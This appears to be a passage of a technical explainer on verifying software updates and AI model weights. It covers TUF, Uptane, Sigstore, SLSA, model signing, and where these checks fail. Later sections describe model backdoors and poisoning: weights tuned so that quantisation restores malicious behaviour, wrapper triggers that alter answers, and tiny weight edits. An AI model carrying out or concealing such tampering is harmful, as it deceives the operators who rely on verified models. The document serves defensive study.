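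The first useful evidence came within hours, when users of the social network X noticed Grok raising "white genocide" in public answers to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI confirmed the unauthorised change the next day. It promised to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders look for unwanted instructions, but they still have to trust that xAI runs the prompt it publishes.

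### How well does the pattern hold?

Delivery looked normal in SolarWinds and all the package attacks because the attackers used the publisher's own channel. The Notepad++ attack was the exception because the attackers controlled the website's reply but not the place where the real installers were stored. Victims could have detected it during the download, before the malicious program ran.

Later connections do not always look unusual, however. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of packages from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the malware sent stolen passwords to a server belonging to Session, a private messaging service, which the attackers chose because companies were unlikely to block it. If that failed, the malware uploaded the data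 to GitHub, as in the Tensorlake attack.

How unusual such connections look depends on the machine. A programmer's laptop might contact both services on any day. A model server has no obvious reason to use a messaging service, and an allow-list would block the connection. GitHub is harder to block because many build machines need it to fetch source code. An operator can let them read from GitHub through an internal mirror and block direct connections, but must then keep the mirror up to date with everything the developers use.

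The pattern also partly reflects the kind of malware in these cases. Nearly all of it stole passwords, which it had to send to the attacker to be of use. An attacker who wanted a model to give bad advice would not need to extract anything, and the Grok change shows how little traffic such an attack can involve. A backdoor in model weights could involve just as little. A malicious update that never makes an unusual connection is also less likely to be found, and so less likely to appear in a list like this one.

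Analysts may notice even an unusual connection too late to prevent a theft. The malicious LiteLLM releases could steal passwords as soon as Python started, so the theft would already be over if an analyst noticed the new domain an hour later. Blocking the connection prevents the loss, and an operator can do this without knowing that the package is malicious. Logs still help investigators work out which machines sent data and which passwords to replace.

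The table shows the earliest signal that an operator receiving the update could have used, and the time from the first malicious release or change to the first known discovery or report.

| Case | Attacker's position | First useful signal | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | publisher's build server | DNS lookups under an unfamiliar domain, about two weeks after installation | about 8.5 months |
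| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | publisher's PyPI account | DNS lookup of an imitation domain | 69 minutes |
| telnyx | publisher's PyPI account | connection to an unfamiliar IP address | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| element-data 0.23.3 | publisher's pipeline and keys | probably an upload to a new destination | within about 12 hours |
| Tensorlake 0.5.144 | publisher's source code and pipeline | Ethereum lookup or unfamiliar domain during installation | about 11 minutes |
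| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | publisher's GitHub accounts and pipeline | DNS lookup of an imitation domain | 27 minutes |
| Notepad++ | update server | updater downloading from an unfamiliar server | several months |
| Grok | inside the operator | strange replies, with no known network signal | hours |

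## How does a machine check that an update is authentic?

In most of these attacks, the malicious update came from the usual server over a properly encrypted connection. A machine that checks only the connection will install such an update, so machines must also check the file itself. Publishers and operators combine several methods for this, because each method fails to stop some attacks.

### Digests and signatures

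Suppose the bank's server is about to install new weights from models.example.com. It can compare the file's digest with the one the laboratory published. This check is reliable only if the published digest comes from somewhere the attacker can't alter, which rules out the website that hosts the file. Some tools instead record a file's digest at the first download and compare later downloads with it. As Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out, this fails if the first download was malicious. The tool will then accept the malicious file and reject the genuine one.

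With a digital signature, the server no longer needs a trusted digest for every release. The laboratory computes the file's digest and uses its private key to turn that digest into a signature. The server computes the digest of the file it received and uses the laboratory's public key to check that the signature matches it. The server needs to obtain this key only once to check any later release, even one from an untrusted mirror. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. That signer was the laboratory, provided that the server has the right public key and nobody has stolen the private one.

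Publishers call this code signing, and most operating systems use it. Several attacks still work:

- **Rollback.** The attacker serves an old release with a known security hole. Its signature is still valid.
- **Freeze.** The attacker keeps serving the current release and hides newer ones, so the machine never receives a security fix.
- **Mix-and-match.** The attacker combines genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with old serving software.
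- **Key theft.** The attacker steals the private key and signs a malicious file.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification that addresses all four attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the authority to sign among four roles. Each role has one or more keys and a threshold, the number of keys that must sign. The signatures cover small files of information about the updates, not the updates themselves. Each file has a version number and an expiry date.

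| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the public keys and thresholds of all the roles | offline |
| Targets | the name, length and digest of each file that clients may install | offline |
| Snapshot | the current version number of every targets file | offline |
| Timestamp | the version number and digest of the current snapshot file | online, so that a program can sign often |

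The targets role can delegate part of its authority. The laboratory might let its model team sign for weights and its software team sign for the serving software. Each team then publishes its own signed list, and clients ignore any entry outside that team's part of the repository.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the bank's updater last ran yesterday. It stored version 4 of the root file, version 211 of the timestamp file and version 37 of the snapshot file. That snapshot gave version 20 for the model list and version 12 for the software list. Overnight, the laboratory released new weights and new serving software to go with them. The updater runs at 14:00 and goes through these steps:

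1. **Time.** The updater notes the time and uses it for every expiry check, so that a file can't expire halfway through the update.
2. **Root.** It asks for version 5 of the root file. There isn't one, so it keeps version 4 and checks that this has not expired.
3. **Timestamp.** It downloads version 212 of the timestamp file. It checks the signature, that the version is no lower than 211 and that the expiry time is after 14:00.
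4. **Snapshot.** It downloads version 38 of the snapshot file and checks that its digest matches the one in the timestamp file. It also checks the signature and the expiry date, and that no list has disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
5. **Targets.** It downloads the main targets file, which gives the teams' keys, and then version 21 of the model list and version 13 of the software list. Each version must match the snapshot, enough of the right keys must have signed, and no list may have expired.
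6. **Files.** It downloads the weights, stopping at the length in the model list, and compares their digest with the one in the list. Only then does it pass the weights to the program that installs them. It treats the serving software in the same way.

If the laboratory had replaced some root keys, the updater would have found a version 5 at step 2. It would accept version 5 only if it had enough signatures from the keys in version 4 and enough from the keys in version 5. A machine that has been off for two years checks every version it missed in order, using the keys in each version to verify the next.

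An attacker who controls the repository but has no keys might try a rollback by serving last month's timestamp file, version 180. The updater rejects it at step 3 because 180 is lower than 211. If the attacker combines the new timestamp file with an old snapshot, the digests don't match at step 4. A newly installed updater has no stored version numbers to compare, so it relies on the expiry dates. The laboratory can still withdraw a bad release by signing a new list, with a higher version number, that contains the old weights.

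To freeze the bank's server, the attacker can keep serving version 211 of the timestamp file. If timestamp files expire after a day, the updater can detect the problem within a day and raise an alarm, though it still can't get the update. However, the specification has the updater stop without an error, before the expiry check, if the timestamp file has the same version number as the stored one. An updater that followed these steps literally would miss the freeze until the root file expired, perhaps a year later. The updater should therefore also check the expiry date of the timestamp file it already has.

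In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker might offer version 21 of the model list with version 12 of the software list. Both lists have valid signatures from their teams, but the snapshot requires version 13 of the software list, so the updater rejects version 12 at step 5.

Frequent signing requires the laboratory to run a signing service without interruption, because if the service fails for more than a day, every client will report a possible attack. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these regular signatures as the most controversial part of TUF, because they address quite a narrow threat. But without them, a client that receives no updates for a month can't tell whether none were released or someone withheld a security fix.

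Because TUF divides authority, what a thief can do depends on which keys they steal. The table assumes that the thief also controls the repository.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | hide new releases until the snapshot file expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | also combine genuine lists that don't belong together, but none older than the client has already seen |
| Timestamp, snapshot and enough of the model team's keys | also make clients install malicious weights, but not malicious serving software |
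| Enough root keys | replace all the other keys, then install anything |

The third row has an exception. TUF allows the snapshot file to omit the lists' digests and give only their version numbers. If it does, a thief with the model team's keys can replace the newest model list without the timestamp or snapshot keys, as long as the version number stays the same.

If all the checks pass, the bank knows that the publisher's targets role currently approves this file under this name. This assumes that the updater started with a genuine root file, that its clock is roughly right and that nobody has stolen enough keys.

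### Uptane's two repositories

Under TUF, every client normally sees the same lists, but a carmaker needs to send different software to different vehicles. Each vehicle also contains many small computers from various suppliers. The carmaker could sign a separate list for each vehicle, but would then have to keep the signing key online, where it is easier to steal.

Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF to vehicles, uses two repositories. The Image repository stores all the software, along with signed lists of file lengths and digests. It is controlled mainly by people, who update it fairly rarely. The Director repository is an automated service that looks up each vehicle in a private database and signs instructions for that vehicle on demand.

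A vehicle's main computer performs TUF's checks on both repositories and then compares the results. It accepts an update only if both list the same length and digests for the file. An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore choose only from software that the Image repository lists. The lists should include a release counter and the type of hardware, which stop that attacker from choosing an old version or software for a different part. An attacker who controls only the Image repository can add malicious software to it, but the Director won't send any vehicle an instruction to install it. The standard assumes that no attacker controls both.

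Some small computers in a vehicle can't perform all these checks, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's list, as long as the main computer has done the full comparison first. An attacker with the Director's keys could still send malicious software to such a computer by taking over the main computer or connecting to the vehicle's internal network.

Each vehicle also sends the Director a signed report with the name, length and digests of the software on each of its computers. The carmaker can use this report to learn which version each computer has installed. A record of the download alone would not show this.

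The bank could adapt this design for its model servers. The laboratory's repository would serve as the Image repository, and the bank would run a Director that listed only the releases the bank had approved. The servers would then install only updates that were both authentic and authorised.

### Sigstore's short-lived keys

With TUF and Uptane, publishers still have to protect some keys for years. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* quotes a manager who liked not having to worry about long-lasting keys when using Sigstore, a free signing service.<br>

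*Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) groups Sigstore with other "next-generation" tools that create a new key for each signing session and then discard it. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out the process. Suppose Alice, an engineer at the laboratory, signs a release:

1. Alice logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming her identity. An automated release pipeline can get a token in a similar way.
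2. Her signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to Alice's account, typically for ten minutes. It also records the certificate in a public log.
4. The program signs the file and sends the signature, the certificate and the file's digest to Rekor, another public log. Rekor returns a signed timestamp, and the program discards the private key.

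The certificate has expired by the time the bank downloads the file, perhaps months later, so the bank's server checks that Rekor's timestamp falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. It also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to Alice's account and that the signature matches the file.

A valid result shows that somebody who could log in as Alice signed this file at that time. That person may have stolen her password, or Alice herself may not have been authorised to release the file. The check also depends on Fulcio and the identity provider being trustworthy. An attacker who controls Fulcio can issue a certificate in anyone's name.

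The bank must also decide whose signatures to accept for each file, because anyone with an account can get a valid Sigstore signature. PyPI's *Security model* describes how this works for Python packages, which can carry attestations (signed statements about where a release came from). If a project's releases normally come from one source repository, a client can detect when a new release comes from another or has no attestation. If earlier releases had attestations, this check could stop an attacker who uploads a package directly with a stolen password.

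A company's internal packages need a similar rule. Some installation tools look for a package in both private and public repositories and choose the highest version number. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan exploited this by publishing packages under the names of companies' internal ones, and got his code into Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. A signature doesn't prevent this if the client accepts any signer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes that each repository add its own signature and that clients specify which repository may supply which names. Uptane already has a similar list of which repositories must sign for each file.

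### Transparency logs

Rekor and Fulcio's log are transparency logs, which let outsiders detect any change to old entries. The operator computes a digest of each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, repeating this until one digest, called the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. The operator signs the root, which changes if any entry changes.

To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring digest at each level of the tree. The client combines these digests with the entry's digest and checks that the result matches the signed root. A log of *n* entries has about log₂ *n* levels, so with a billion entries the proof needs only 30 digests, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

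A dishonest operator could show the bank one log and everyone else another, each with valid proofs. To detect this, independent parties have to compare the signed roots they receive.

A log also accepts malicious entries. If an attacker signs a release with Alice's account, Rekor records it like any other, and the bank's check passes. But the attacker can't hide the entry, so Alice can discover a release she didn't make. Trail of Bits has been preparing rekor-monitor for wider use. This tool alerts publishers when their identity appears in a new entry, but someone has to run it and respond to the alerts. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, misbehaviour by Rekor or Fulcio may go undetected if no outside party monitors the logs.

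Even a prompt alert comes after publication, and the malware in the LiteLLM attacks could steal passwords within seconds of installation. Public entries can also help attackers. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) notes that attackers have used the public logs of website certificates to find new domains to target.

### Provenance under in-toto and SLSA

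A signature on a finished program doesn't show how it was built. SolarWinds, for example, signed a program that did not match the company's source code. Provenance records help by linking a file to its source code and the process that produced it.

in-toto is a framework for such records. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps of the release process and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of its inputs and outputs. A client can then check that the right people or machines performed every step, and that the files leaving one step are those that entered the next. If someone replaced the source code between the review and the build, the digests would differ.

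These records can travel with the update. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the format that Sigstore uses. An in-toto statement lists the digests of the files it concerns, an envelope adds a signature to the statement, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how far to trust a provenance record. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

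| Level | Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing |
| 1 | a record of how somebody built the package | mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | a signed record from a hosted build service | tampering after the build |
| 3 | a hardened build service | tampering during the build |

At level 1, an attacker who replaces the package can write a new record. At level 2, the attacker would need the build service's signature. Level 3 also protects the service from the builds it runs, for example by keeping its signing key where no build can access it.

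The bank could require level 3 and accept an update only if the record names the laboratory's source repository and usual build service. If the service's record is accurate, this would show where the update came from and how the service built it, but not that the source code was safe.

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added levels for source code (SLSA, 2025). They cover how each change entered the repository and whether it followed the owner's rules. The project is still developing levels for the build machine and for the packages a program depends on.

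### Secure boot and firmware

Firmware starts before the operating system, so malicious firmware could interfere with any check the operating system makes. With secure boot, a machine that is switched on first runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into a chip. This program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, using a public key, or the digest of one, fixed in the hardware. If the signature is valid, that firmware starts and checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system.

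Signatures alone would still allow a rollback to an older release, so many chips also have a counter that can only go up. Each firmware release carries a security version number, and the chip won't start a release whose number is lower than the counter. After a successful update that fixes a serious flaw, the machine raises the counter. Some chips store the counter in fuses that they burn one at a time, so a counter with 32 fuses can go up only 32 times. Once the counter has gone up, the machine can't return to a release with a lower number, even if the new firmware turns out to be faulty.

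Ordinary PCs have relied mainly on lists of blocked programs instead, and attackers have exploited gaps in those lists. BlackLotus, malware that the security company ESET described in 2023, installed an old Windows start-up program with a flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but most computers still accepted the old program's signature. Blocking it would also have stopped older recovery discs from starting, so Microsoft introduced the block in stages.

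Secure boot shows that the machine started with firmware signed by an accepted key and, if there is a counter, that the firmware is not too old. It assumes that the permanent program has no serious flaws and that the manufacturer has protected its keys. In 2024 the security company Binarly found hundreds of computer models that relied on test keys marked "DO NOT TRUST". Secure boot normally stops at the operating system, so it doesn't check the AI model's weights, which the machine loads later.

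### When the attacker controls the release process

An attacker who controls the publisher's approved release process can produce an update that passes all of these checks. The right roles sign it, the log contains it, and the provenance record correctly names the usual source repository and build service. The second malicious LiteLLM release came this way, from the company's own pipeline. Uptane's scope explicitly excludes malware in a trusted package and attacks on the build system.

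Sometimes the attacker is an official member of the project. McCann cites the 2024 backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer and then published two releases containing the backdoor. The signatures were valid because Jia Tan was authorised to make releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer.

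Publishers can make such attacks harder by requiring several people to approve each release. If a release needs *k* of *n* keys, and an attacker can steal each key with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of stealing enough is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key and the thefts are independent, a system that needs one key has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a system that needs three of five keys has about a 1 in 100,000 chance. Sigstore divides its root keys among five people at different companies and universities for this reason. But thefts are often not independent. LiteLLM required approval from two engineers, and the attacker stole both engineers' tokens through the same pipeline. Extra approvers also add little security if they all sign the pipeline's output without examining it.

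In an isolated build, the publisher uses a fresh machine, gives it only the inputs it needs and destroys it afterwards. This prevents malware from remaining on the server between builds, as it did at SolarWinds. It doesn't protect against malicious code that is already in the source repository.

An independent rebuild can reveal tampering even when an attacker controls the publisher's build server. It requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Several organisations build the program separately and compare digests. If the publisher's digest differs from everyone else's, something changed during the publisher's build. A rebuild of xz Utils from its public repository would also have differed from the official release, because part of the malicious code was only in the release archive.

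Getting identical files takes work, because programs often include the build time, a folder name or a list of files in arbitrary order, and developers have to remove each such difference. Debian, a large Linux project, has done this for the great majority of its packages. Training a model is harder to repeat exactly, so rebuilding is more useful for serving software than for weights. The organisations should also use different compilers where they can. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compromised compiler can add a backdoor to a program with clean source code, and everyone who used that compiler would get the same malicious file. If the backdoor is in the source code, every rebuild will contain it.

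An operator can also wait before installing new releases. If the bank's servers had refused any release less than three days old, they would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, telnyx, element-data and Tensorlake, which were all discovered within about half a day. The rule would not have helped with the SolarWinds compromise, which took months to discover. The wait also delays every security fix by three days, much as a freeze attack would, so the bank would need a way to approve urgent fixes sooner.

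## How are model weights verified, and where do the checks fail?

A model usually arrives as a folder of files. The bank's 70-billion-parameter model might consist of 30 weight files of nearly 5 GB each, a settings file, a tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) and a chat template (which formats conversations for the model). Signing each file separately would allow a mix-and-match attack, which combines validly signed files from different versions, such as new weights and an old tokeniser.

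### One signature for a whole folder

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids this by covering the whole folder with one signature. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format. A signing program goes through these steps:

1. It computes a digest of every file in the folder.
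2. It lists each file's path next to its digest, in an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the list.
4. It saves the list, the signature and any certificate in one separate file, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls a detached signature.

Signing doesn't change the model's own files, and the signature file for the bank's model would be only a few kilobytes. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the description of the project's own tool, a program verifies the model by checking the signature on the list of digests, recomputing the digests and comparing them with the list. The check fails if someone has changed, removed or renamed a listed file. Publishers can sign with Sigstore's short-lived keys, an ordinary key pair or their company's certificates. The last two also work in a data centre with no internet connection.

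The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes integrity claims from provenance claims. In an integrity claim, a named party vouches for a model with a particular digest. A provenance claim also describes how the model was produced. A basic OMS signature makes only an integrity claim, so it doesn't show how the model was trained.

A signature need not cover every file. An example in Sigstore's documentation leaves out README.md and the files used by the version-control program git. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, tells users to skip git's files during verification. These omissions are fairly harmless, because a model server normally reads none of those files. But a publisher could use the same option to leave out the chat template, and an attacker could then rewrite the template without invalidating the signature. An operator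 therefore needs to know which files a valid signature covers before relying on it.

### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which claims that NGC was the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

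Verification is less automatic. Google (2025) recommended checking a model's signature before every use, including when someone uploads it to a hub or selects it for deployment. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposed that hubs themselves check signatures when models are uploaded. NVIDIA's serving product, NIM, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but operators have to check the signature separately by hand. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to look up the model's version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command.

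This procedure checks a newly downloaded copy, so the operator still has to make sure NIM runs the same files. The certificate comes from the catalogue's server, so an attacker who controlled that server could replace the certificate, the model and the signature together. The operator can guard against this by using a certificate saved earlier, or by confirming the certificate through another route.

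Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user. It introduces an add-on that checks models automatically before programs in a Kubernetes cluster use them. Kliukovkin notes that the add-on works only on services labelled for it, and that it checks files already on disk. It can't compare those files with a digest that the operator chose in advance.

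### Four routes to the serving machine

One place for an automatic check is admission, when Kubernetes decides whether to accept a new copy of a service. An admission check reads the service's configuration and can reject it, but it runs before the model arrives. It can therefore guarantee which model the server receives only if the configuration gives a digest and the component that fetches the model enforces it. Kliukovkin's study of KServe, from July 2026, compares four delivery routes:

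| Route | What fetches the model | Reusable copy on the machine | Can an admission check guarantee the files? | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model image in a helper container ("modelcar") | container runtime | yes | yes | available |
| Model image attached as a read-only volume | Kubernetes, through the container runtime | yes | yes | merged |
| Model image fetched by the download helper | download helper | no | no | under review |
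| Files from object storage or a model hub | download helper | no | no | available |

On the first two routes, the configuration can identify the image by its digest, and the container runtime then accepts only matching data. On the other two, the configuration only passes an address to the download helper. An admission check could look up which files "latest" refers to, but "latest" may refer to different files by the time the helper downloads them. Even on the volume route, existing admission tools need custom settings to find the model's digest.

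The first two routes also avoid repeat downloads. At 140 GB, another copy of the service gave its first answer in 11.7 seconds on the volume route, compared with 40.7 minutes from object storage. The first delivery took longer with an image, at 76 minutes compared with 39, because the container runtime wrote the image to disk and then unpacked it on the same disk.

Kliukovkin ran these tests on one machine with a disk limit of about 131 MB/s, using random data in place of real weights. The results therefore leave out the time a real server needs to load a model into its GPUs. The ratio of 208 also depends on the disk, and would be nearer 20 if a disk ten times faster cut the download to about four minutes.

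### Pinning a digest or checking a signature

Kliukovkin proposes having the download helper check the models it fetches, because every byte of them passes through it. As of July 2026, KServe had not adopted this design. The design offers two checks, which an operator can use separately or together.

With digest pinning, the operator writes the expected digest in the configuration, and the helper rejects anything else. For a folder, the expected digest is the digest of the list of file digests. A pin allows only one version of a model, so an attacker can't substitute an older release, but the operator has to change the pin for every update. A pin doesn't show who made the model, so if the operator pins a malicious one by mistake, the helper will install it. The proposal also doesn't yet handle Hugging Face addresses well when their contents can change.

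With a signature check, the operator names an acceptable signer rather than a specific file. New releases from that signer then pass without a configuration change, but the rule must also name the model and version to keep out rollbacks and substitutions. A signature check establishes authenticity, while a pin comes closer to checking authorisation because it ties the download to a file the operator chose.

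Computing a digest costs almost nothing if the helper does it during the download:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Digest computed during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Digest computed afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

For a 140 GB model, computing the digest after the download added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the files no longer fitted in memory and the program had to read them from disk again. Computing it during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself. That check may involve some network requests, but the time it takes doesn't grow with the size of the model.

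The operator must also decide what happens when a check fails. In the proposal's strict mode, any failure, even a crash of the checking program, stops the service from starting. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore block the service by deleting the signature. A lenient mode starts the service anyway and records a warning, which is useful while an operator introduces signing but doesn't stop an attack.

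### Between the check and the use

Suppose the helper finishes checking the bank's model at 14:41 and the model server begins to read it at 14:42. Another container in the same pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) can replace a file in that minute if it can write to the model's folder, and the server will load the replacement. An administrator who is allowed to run commands inside the pod can do the same.

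The gap can last much longer than a minute. Kubernetes doesn't run the helper again when only the model server restarts, so if the server crashes a week later, it loads whatever is then in the folder without rechecking it. Kliukovkin's design gives the server read-only access to the folder, but this doesn't stop other containers from writing to it. The Sigstore add-on has a prototype mode that keeps rechecking the files.

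Gan and Ghodsi argue for verifying a model before every use, partly because of insider attacks. They cite a 2024 case in which an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged the company's internal models. A check done only at download would not detect changes an insider made later.

### Quantised copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, often made by a third party. The laboratory's signature doesn't match this copy. The third party can sign it, but that shows only who produced it. To confirm that the copy is faithful to the signed original, someone would have to repeat the quantisation and compare digests, as with a reproducible build.

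Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether publishers record enough information for this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a format that people often use to run models on their own computers. Two contained no weight files. For each of the other 198, the researchers examined one file's header and the published description. They looked for four inputs:

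- the original weights
- the version of the quantising program
- any calibration data, which are statistics that help the program decide where accuracy matters most
- the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor

None of the 198 copies had a complete record. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, and 19 descriptions named the program's version. But no description or file header fully recorded the build environment. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for it. The missing records don't show that the copies are impossible to reproduce.

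The environment matters because of rounding. The quantising program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest rounding error. Some builds of the program calculate *a* × *b* + *c* by rounding once, at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. When two scales are almost equally good, this tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored weights.

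Liu and Tsai quantised the same model with the default build of llama.cpp, a popular program for this, on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different type of processor. The results differed in three of the four formats they tested. All four matched after they used a compiler setting to turn off the single-rounding calculation. The setting made no clear difference to the model's quality, but it was not the default in September 2026.

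The researchers then tried to reproduce eight published files from four of the repositories, whose publisher had shared the original weights, the calibration data and the program version. Using only the descriptions, they reproduced one. When they also used the compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, which they could read from the published files, seven of the eight matched exactly on the Linux machine and five on the Apple computer. The file that matched on neither came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on the instruction set of the processor used to build it.

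Calibration data are harder to reproduce. When the researchers recalculated them for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Using the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (its separate arrays of weights), so a publisher has to supply the exact calibration data. Even without a full record, someone could reproduce at least three of the 198 files by trying likely environments.

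Accepting a close match instead of an exact one would be risky. In one common format, legitimate copies from two environments differed in 0.22% of their weights, which gives an attacker room to hide changes. Liu and Tsai changed the weights for one token by amounts too small for any of their three statistical tests to detect. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

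Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares models by similarity. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that the kit correctly judged whether two models were related in 107 of the 111 pairs in Cisco's own test, and recognised all the ordinary quantised and fine-tuned copies. It could therefore expose a file falsely described as derived from the laboratory's model. But since it recognises fine-tuned copies, it would probably also judge a backdoored copy to be related to the original.

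Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model sign a list of all the inputs, including the environment and a digest of the calibration data. Others could then repeat the work and publish the result in a transparency log. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires both the environment and the calibration digest in a form that others could use. Sharif (2026) has drafted a standard for recording a model's whole life cycle, including the signing of its weights, but the draft was due to expire on 2 October 2026. The bank can avoid the problem by verifying the laboratory's original, quantising it on its own machines and recording the digest of the result.

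### Templates and settings

A model's answers also depend on files other than its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) demonstrates an attack that alters two such files and leaves the weights, training data and system prompt unchanged. One is the wrapper, a program that prepares each question for the model and processes the answer. The other is the wrapper's settings file. The altered wrapper checks for a hidden marker in its own text and matching values in the settings. If it finds both, it changes the model's answer, for example by adding a sentence. A reviewer who reads only one of the two files may miss the attack.

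Arif and colleagues tested this with fifteen models. A wrapper is ordinary software, so an attacker who can change it could also rewrite answers without such an elaborate trigger. A check that covers only the weights would pass in both cases.

An OMS signature can protect templates and settings if they are in the signed folder and the publisher has not excluded them. A GGUF file stores the chat template with the weights, so one digest covers both. Wrappers often come from elsewhere, such as a code repository, and operators usually write their own system prompts. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. An operator could sign its own prompts and settings the same way.

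### Backdoors in signed weights

A signature check won't detect a backdoor that was in the model before signing. Ordinary tests may not reveal it either, because the model can behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Signing during training, as Google recommends, gives an attacker fewer chances to alter the weights unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the training data are already malicious.

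Quantising a model can itself trigger malicious behaviour. Suppose a format rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, so that 0.28 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can train a malicious model, then adjust its weights within these rounding ranges until the full-precision version behaves well. When somebody quantises that version, the rounding removes the adjustments and the malicious behaviour returns.

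In such an attack, the laboratory's signature is valid and nobody has tampered with the quantisation, so repeating it independently would produce the same malicious file. Liu and Tsai exclude this attack from what their method can detect, and cite *Mind the Gap*, which demonstrated it earlier. When they ran that paper's code on a small model, the attack did not work, so it may be difficult to carry out in practice. The bank should at least test the quantised version it will run, not just the original, although this will reveal a backdoor only if a test happens to trigger it.

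### Sentry

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to check a model as it loads into GPU memory, so it can detect changes made to a file on disk after an earlier check. It also works with remote direct memory access, which bypasses the main processor (CPU).

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree, whereas an ordinary program hashes a file from start to finish. Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer, which helps an auditor confirm that fine-tuning changed only certain layers.

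Computing the digest of GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. At the same rate, the bank's 140 GB model would take about seven minutes. Kliukovkin could ignore this delay because his disk was slower than the hashing, but it would matter on a fast network. Sentry's quickest method was between 11 and 269 times faster than the CPU for most of the hash functions that Gan and Ghodsi tested. The advantage was smaller for SHA-256, at most about 30 times in their main tests, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry's quickest method used only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL.

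The largest model in Sentry's tests was GPT2-XL, and Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs. It also needs publishers to provide signatures made for its digests, which differ from ordinary file digests. If the serving software converts the weights to another format as it loads them, the digest won't match. Sentry also assumes that the machine running the check has not been compromised, so an intruder with full control of that machine could report a false result.

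### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel, 2025) addresses an earlier stage by recording how a model was made. It describes software that runs alongside each step, such as preparing data or fine-tuning. The software computes digests of everything that enters and leaves the step and records what happened in between. Each record also contains a digest of each input's own record, so the records form a chain back to the original data. Atlas stores them in a transparency log based on Sigstore's Rekor.

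Each step runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The processor also provides the key used to sign the record. This makes it difficult for a cloud company to run a different training program and then sign a false record of it.

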